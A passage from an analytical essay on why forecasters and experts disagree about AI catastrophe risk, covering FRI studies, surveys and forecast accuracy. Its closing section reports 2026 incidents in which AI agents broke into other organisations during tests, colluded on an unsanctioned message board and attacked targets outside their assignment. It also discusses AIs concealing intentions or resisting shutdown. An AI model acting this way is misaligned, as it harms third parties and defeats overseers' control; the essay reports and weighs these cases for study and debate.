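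The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with two participants, a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

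| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Yael's figures are consistent, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. To find the expected gap, FRI combined the two people's chances of a yes into one figure, 22.2%. The expected gap is then

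0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is one point less than now. FRI puts the improvement at about 5% of the disagreement, using a logarithmic measure. The gap shrinks only if the answer is no, because Yael then becomes less worried. A yes would move them further apart.

Poor questions do not fully explain this. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone who is very sure must expect to stay very sure after almost any piece of news. The participants also forecast on one crux at a time, so the study does not show how much several surprising answers together would move them.

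Many of the cruxes would change only one side's estimates. The concerned group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would become much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who forecast that question said the answer would not affect their estimate at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each side would pay most attention to people like themselves, so a test that depends on what one side's experts think is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

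People may also be poor at predicting how events would change their estimates. The concerned participants predicted what chance of catastrophe they would give if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour on a later version. They had mostly said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but several changed them during the project because of attention from policymakers. FRI notes that there is little evidence on how well anyone makes conditional forecasts.

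### What the two groups still disagreed about

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The next table gives their median forecasts of when AI would first cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in well-being. The columns do not add up to 100% because the figures are medians.

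| When | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how bad things would get. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.02%.

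Some of these differences had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. These views resemble the broad intuitions that Sotala and his friend found behind their own disagreement, and no single event before 2030 is likely to overturn them.

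The study was small, and FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to people with more moderate views. A journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### Saying in advance what a result would mean

Blake and Yael at least said beforehand how each answer would affect their estimates. Without such a commitment, people can treat any result as support for their view. If an AI system misbehaves in a test, a worried observer may say this proves the danger, while an optimist may say it shows the tests are working. If the system behaves well, the worried observer may say it is hiding its intentions, and the optimist that it is safe. Any one of these readings may be reasonable. But nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whichever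 way a test turns out, because their current estimate is an average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely they think that result is.

Hanson's advice to test ideas near home before applying them far away therefore works best if both sides agree in advance on what the nearby results would mean. Suppose they disagree about whether a highly intelligent machine would give up an absurd goal. Researchers train a small AI system to fill a simulated world with blue tiles, then make it much better at reasoning and let it revise its goals. Both sides agree beforehand that the system has dropped the goal if it spends less than a tenth of its time on tiles. One observer, the believer, is 80% sure that highly intelligent machines abandon absurd goals, while another, the doubter, puts the chance at only 20%.

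Before the test, they agree that there is an even chance that the small system resembles a highly intelligent machine in the ways that matter. If it does, it should drop the tiles 90% of the time if the believer is right and 10% of the time if he is wrong. If it doesn't, they expect it to drop them 30% of the time in either case. Overall, the chances of its dropping the tiles are

if the believer is right: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

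if the believer is wrong: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 20%.

If the system drops the tiles, the likelihood ratio is 3. The believer goes from 80% to 92% and the doubter from 20% to 43%. If it keeps the tiles, the ratio is 40/80, or 1/2, and the believer falls to 67% and the doubter to 11%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 49 in the first case and 56 in the second, so one test does not end the dispute, but each has named a result that would count against their view.

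### "That case is nothing like the real one"

The loser of such a test can always object that a small system in a simulated world is nothing like a superhuman AGI, and nobody can prove otherwise until someone builds one. But a person who thinks so should state that before the test, by assigning a low probability that the two are alike. The table shows what the believer would then conclude.

| Chance that the small system resembles the real case | His estimate if it drops the goal | His estimate if it keeps the goal |
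|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 92% | 67% |
| 10% | 84% | 78% |
| 0% | 80% | 80% |

A person can protect an intuition from a bad result only by giving up nearly all the support that a good result would have brought. Likewise, a doubter who dismisses reassuring results from small systems as irrelevant can't cite alarming results from the same systems as warnings without explaining why only the alarming ones apply to larger systems.

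Sometimes the objection is correct. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness. Supporters of each theory had to make a prediction about every experiment. When their theory did not bear directly on an experiment, they needed extra assumptions to make a prediction, so they had little confidence in it. Looking for tests that applied to all the theories could also lead the researchers to side issues. An onlooker learns little about a theory from a failed prediction of that kind, so both sides would do well to choose a test that matters more to each of them, even if it is harder to run.

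Researchers can more usefully ask the objector which difference matters, and then vary it. If he says that the small system is too simple, they can repeat the test with a series of larger ones. If the larger ones keep their goals just as firmly, his objection is weaker, though the trend could still change beyond the largest system tested. If he says that the system behaves well only because people are watching, they can loosen the supervision in steps inside a sealed simulation.

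Testing cannot settle a disagreement when the two sides' predictions differ only in the real case. For example, someone may believe that a machine will behave well only until it can overpower everyone, and no safe test can include that moment. The two sides can still test parts of the claim, such as whether systems behave differently when they have evidence that nobody is watching. For the rest, they have to admit that no result they could safely get would change their minds.

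## Who has relevant experience of advanced AI, and how have their intuitions fared?

When Goertzel and Muehlhauser wrote to each other in 2012, neither could check any part of their dispute. AI systems have since become far more capable, and researchers have recorded what hundreds of people with different backgrounds expected to happen. Some of those expectations can now be compared with what happened, but nobody has yet observed an AI system that people could not correct.

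### What each kind of experience covers

| Experience | Feedback it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems | Test scores soon after each change | Systems far more capable than today's |
| Studying AI failures | Whether a system misbehaves in a test, and whether a fix works | Failures too rare or too well hidden to find |
| Computer security | Break-ins that somebody notices | Opponents more capable than people |
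| Economics and history | Long records of growth, jobs and inventions | Any invention that could do research by itself |
| General forecasting | A score for each forecast, usually within two years | Events decades away or without precedent |

Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that people who build AI systems were the most reliable guide to how far away human-level AI was, because they knew how much an impressive result owed to favourable conditions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that a newcomer who sees a program win at Go may conclude that machines will soon do everything, as people did with chess in the 1960s. Someone who has worked on many kinds of problem can list the simplifications that made Go easier. According to Hanson, experienced AI researchers said almost uniformly that they were not close to human-level AI.

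Yet he didn't believe the dates they gave. Researchers often said that human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away, but in one survey they said it would take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do almost everything. If computers can do every job more cheaply, the two should happen at about the same time. Builders also get no feedback on their predictions of how a much more capable system would behave, and many of them could lose their work if the answer is alarming.

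Safety researchers look for failures that builders may never see. A system that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations will seem harmless to nearly everyone who uses it. But a researcher who spends years provoking AI systems into misbehaviour may overestimate how often they misbehave unprovoked, just as a nurse may remember mainly the grey babies who were ill. Many safety researchers also chose the work because they were already worried.

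Security specialists are used to opponents who search for the one weakness the designers missed. This may be the closest experience anyone has to facing an advanced AI that works against the people supervising it. It can help them judge how easily such an AI could get past its safeguards, but it is less help in judging whether an AI would try, which is the question in dispute.

Economists and historians can compare AI with earlier inventions. Hanson counted AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and said that people in each had pointed to demonstrations of new abilities. He also argued that progress usually comes in many small steps. If human-level AI could arrive in a single leap in any year, and the average wait were 200 years, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year. If it requires thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway there after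 decades of work, the chance for next year is far smaller. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. His argument depends on the estimate of "halfway", and nobody could measure how much work was left. Also, no earlier invention could do the research needed to improve itself, which is why Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about abstractions in 2008.

Superforecasters have the best-documented skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Most superforecasters also have no career in AI to protect. But they earned their reputation mainly on politics and economics, where they could often look up how frequently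 similar things had happened. Also, 300 days is only about 1% of the time between 2022 and 2100.

A person's profession may be a poor guide to what they expect, though. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) still found a great deal of disagreement among the experts, which accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. An onlooker who decided to trust economists would therefore still have to choose between economists who disagree.

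### Field's survey of AI experts

AI experts also differ in how much they know about the arguments over AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for how likely someone thinks it is that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that funded the survey.

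Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate such risks. Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. For example, 37% agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation.

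Many respondents did not know the terms that safety researchers use. One was instrumental convergence, their name for the Singularity Institute's idea about shared intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

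People who knew the term better were somewhat more worried. Knowing it correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate the risks, and at −0.30 with agreeing that people can always turn an AI off. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Knowing the term had almost no correlation with agreeing that researchers should be concerned (0.09).

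A handful of people may have produced much of the link. On whether people overstate the risks, the safety researchers' average answer was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose, with an invented figure, that they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. Because they made up 9% of the sample, the difference between them and the rest would by itself create a correlation of about

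−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 1.5) = −0.17,

even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within either group.

Field suggests that some experts doubt the risks because they don't know the research. This may be true, but people who are worried about AI also have more reason to read about it, and people who find the risks silly stop reading early. Friends and employers could influence both what someone reads and what they believe. The same survey also found that experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised machine-learning topic, were more inclined to think AGI too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could take this as a sign of the opposite, that people worry because they know too little machine learning.

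To find out which causes which, somebody has to change what people know and see if their opinions change. Field tried this on a small scale by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and one was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptical experts would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

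### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to estimate dangers including AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for good forecasts and for persuading others. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so on long-term questions FRI rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

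The table gives median forecasts for 2100, from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humans go extinct, assuming that AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last row comes from a survey after the tournament, which asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Without that assumption, the superforecasters who answered it had given a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by AI, and the experts 2%. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the gap remained, so the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen once AGI existed.

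*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. FRI's smaller collaboration the following year had much the same result. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions so distant that no result would ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

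Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, and had wanted to call people instead.

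The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists regard AI as a leading danger. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The 3% figure for extinction is therefore the median estimate of about 30 AI experts who agreed to spend months on the subject, and the median for AI experts in general may be quite different.

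The way FRI asked for the numbers may have affected them too. When it surveyed the public, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An FRI employee thought this mattered less for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already considered the subject. But if even a small part of the effect applied to them, a median of 0.38% or 3% would be much less precise than it looks.

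The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, with a median of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts. This could mean that better judges worry less, but those groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

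The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute included short-term questions partly to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about the long term. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results, including the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

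| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better. But all four results probably reflect the same general improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one result alone.

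The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were almost equally accurate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI those high expectations happened to be closer to the truth.

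Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

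The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. An onlooker who weighted the participants by Cooke's method would have learned almost nothing about whom to believe on extinction.

One likely reason is that people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quoted its finding that the most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. If two groups make the same forecasts, the results can't support one over the other. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 9%.

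Fast progress in AI is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. The superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, so perhaps they should have expected AGI sooner. But by their own figures, even if they were certain that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise only to about 1%. Persuading them to go higher would take evidence or arguments about how AGI would behave.

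### Forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast

In FRI's later surveys, experts still underestimated progress, even after seeing how the 2022 forecasts had turned out. In late 2025, FRI asked the LEAP panel how well AI systems would do on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

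A reader's comment makes this look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. By that measure, the new model added two to the total AI systems had already solved. The experts' forecast for 2030 was still much too low, but a single small test can exaggerate how wrong they were.

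A second example uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In April 2026, the longest tasks that any system could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' median predictions for the end of the year.

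The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had been slower in 2022, but their average now rose about twice as much. On some questions, they now expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, their median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Still, 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer about AI's impact.

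Anyone who collects only forecasts like these will conclude that AI always arrives early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has nearly the opposite collection. By September 2026 its anonymous compilers had settled five well-known predictions and judged four of them wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that AI would make radiologists obsolete.
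- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The compilers look for the loudest forecasts, which are unlikely to be typical, and whether agents "joined the workforce" is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, three of the four failed forecasts were for 2025, and all four came from people who had helped to develop AI or ran companies that did, so experience did not keep them from expecting too much too soon.

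In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly expected progress to be slightly faster than it was. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had some interest in this result, having argued in 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030, but he also admits that his own forecasts for 2026 were too slow.

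Todd's judgement of company leaders conflicts less with the ledger than it appears to. If someone predicts ten achievements for the end of this year and all ten happen nine months late, that person scores zero on a list of hits and misses. Someone who expected the same achievements in ten years' time was much further from the truth, but nobody will mark that forecast wrong until long after people have forgotten it. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. So far, the actual speed of progress has usually been somewhere between the panel's forecasts and the company leaders'.

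Some forecasters use an explicit model, which shows what their predictions depend on. One group estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, and its model relies partly on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the group's estimated dates have moved only slightly earlier. Anyone who doubts that success on METR's tasks carries over to a whole company's programming can see which step of the calculation to question.

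By late 2026 an onlooker could also put questions to AI systems themselves. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten the ten best AI systems in a separate contest, but by a margin that luck could easily explain. AI has caught up quickly in forecasting, as it has in other areas, but as with human forecasters, success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* asks how quickly AI systems' success fades as the questions become less like the ones they have done well on. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

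### What AI agents did in 2026

Someone who was right about the speed of AI progress could still know nothing about how advanced systems would behave. In 2012 there was hardly any behaviour to observe. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of these agents had done things nobody had authorised.

During a test of their security skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations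 during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The developers took such conduct seriously. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the security risk of its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical, and released the model with restrictions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company later shelved the planned release of a successor that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company assessing its own product has reasons to play down a danger, but it also sees test results that outsiders do not. Shelving a product is more convincing than a reassuring report because it costs the company money.

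A worried observer would say that these events fit instrumental convergence. Nobody gave the agents the goal of breaking into another company. They did it because it helped them pursue another goal, and isolating them did not stop them from working together. The observer could add that more capable systems may do this more often. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

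An unworried observer would point out that the July test measured the ability to break into computers, and that Astra's simulated attacks took place with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The agents were trying to get a better score, which is very different from seeking power. People also found out what had happened and responded within weeks. In his 2019 interview, Hanson predicted that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late, and he thought people did their most useful work on a problem once they had a concrete design to examine. On this reading, the events of 2026 were the kind of early warning he expected.

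Both readings are reasonable. The events count against the view that an AI would do only what its instructions covered. They provide less evidence about whether a carefully trained AGI would be benevolent, since companies can respond to such failures by changing how they train and supervise the next system. The unworried observer's case will be stronger if agents exceed their authority less often as developers learn from these cases, while the worried observer's will be stronger if agents do so more often as they become more capable, despite developers' efforts. Two models tested in one simulation are too few to establish either trend.

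People could still stop, examine and retrain all of these agents. A builder who says that problems with AI always turn out to be fixable is drawing only on cases in which somebody had the chance to fix them. Those cases ended well because of that chance, which would be missing with a system that people could not correct. More incidents like these will show how often agents exceed their authority and which safeguards work on them, but they cannot show what a system would do if it could prevent people from switching it off.
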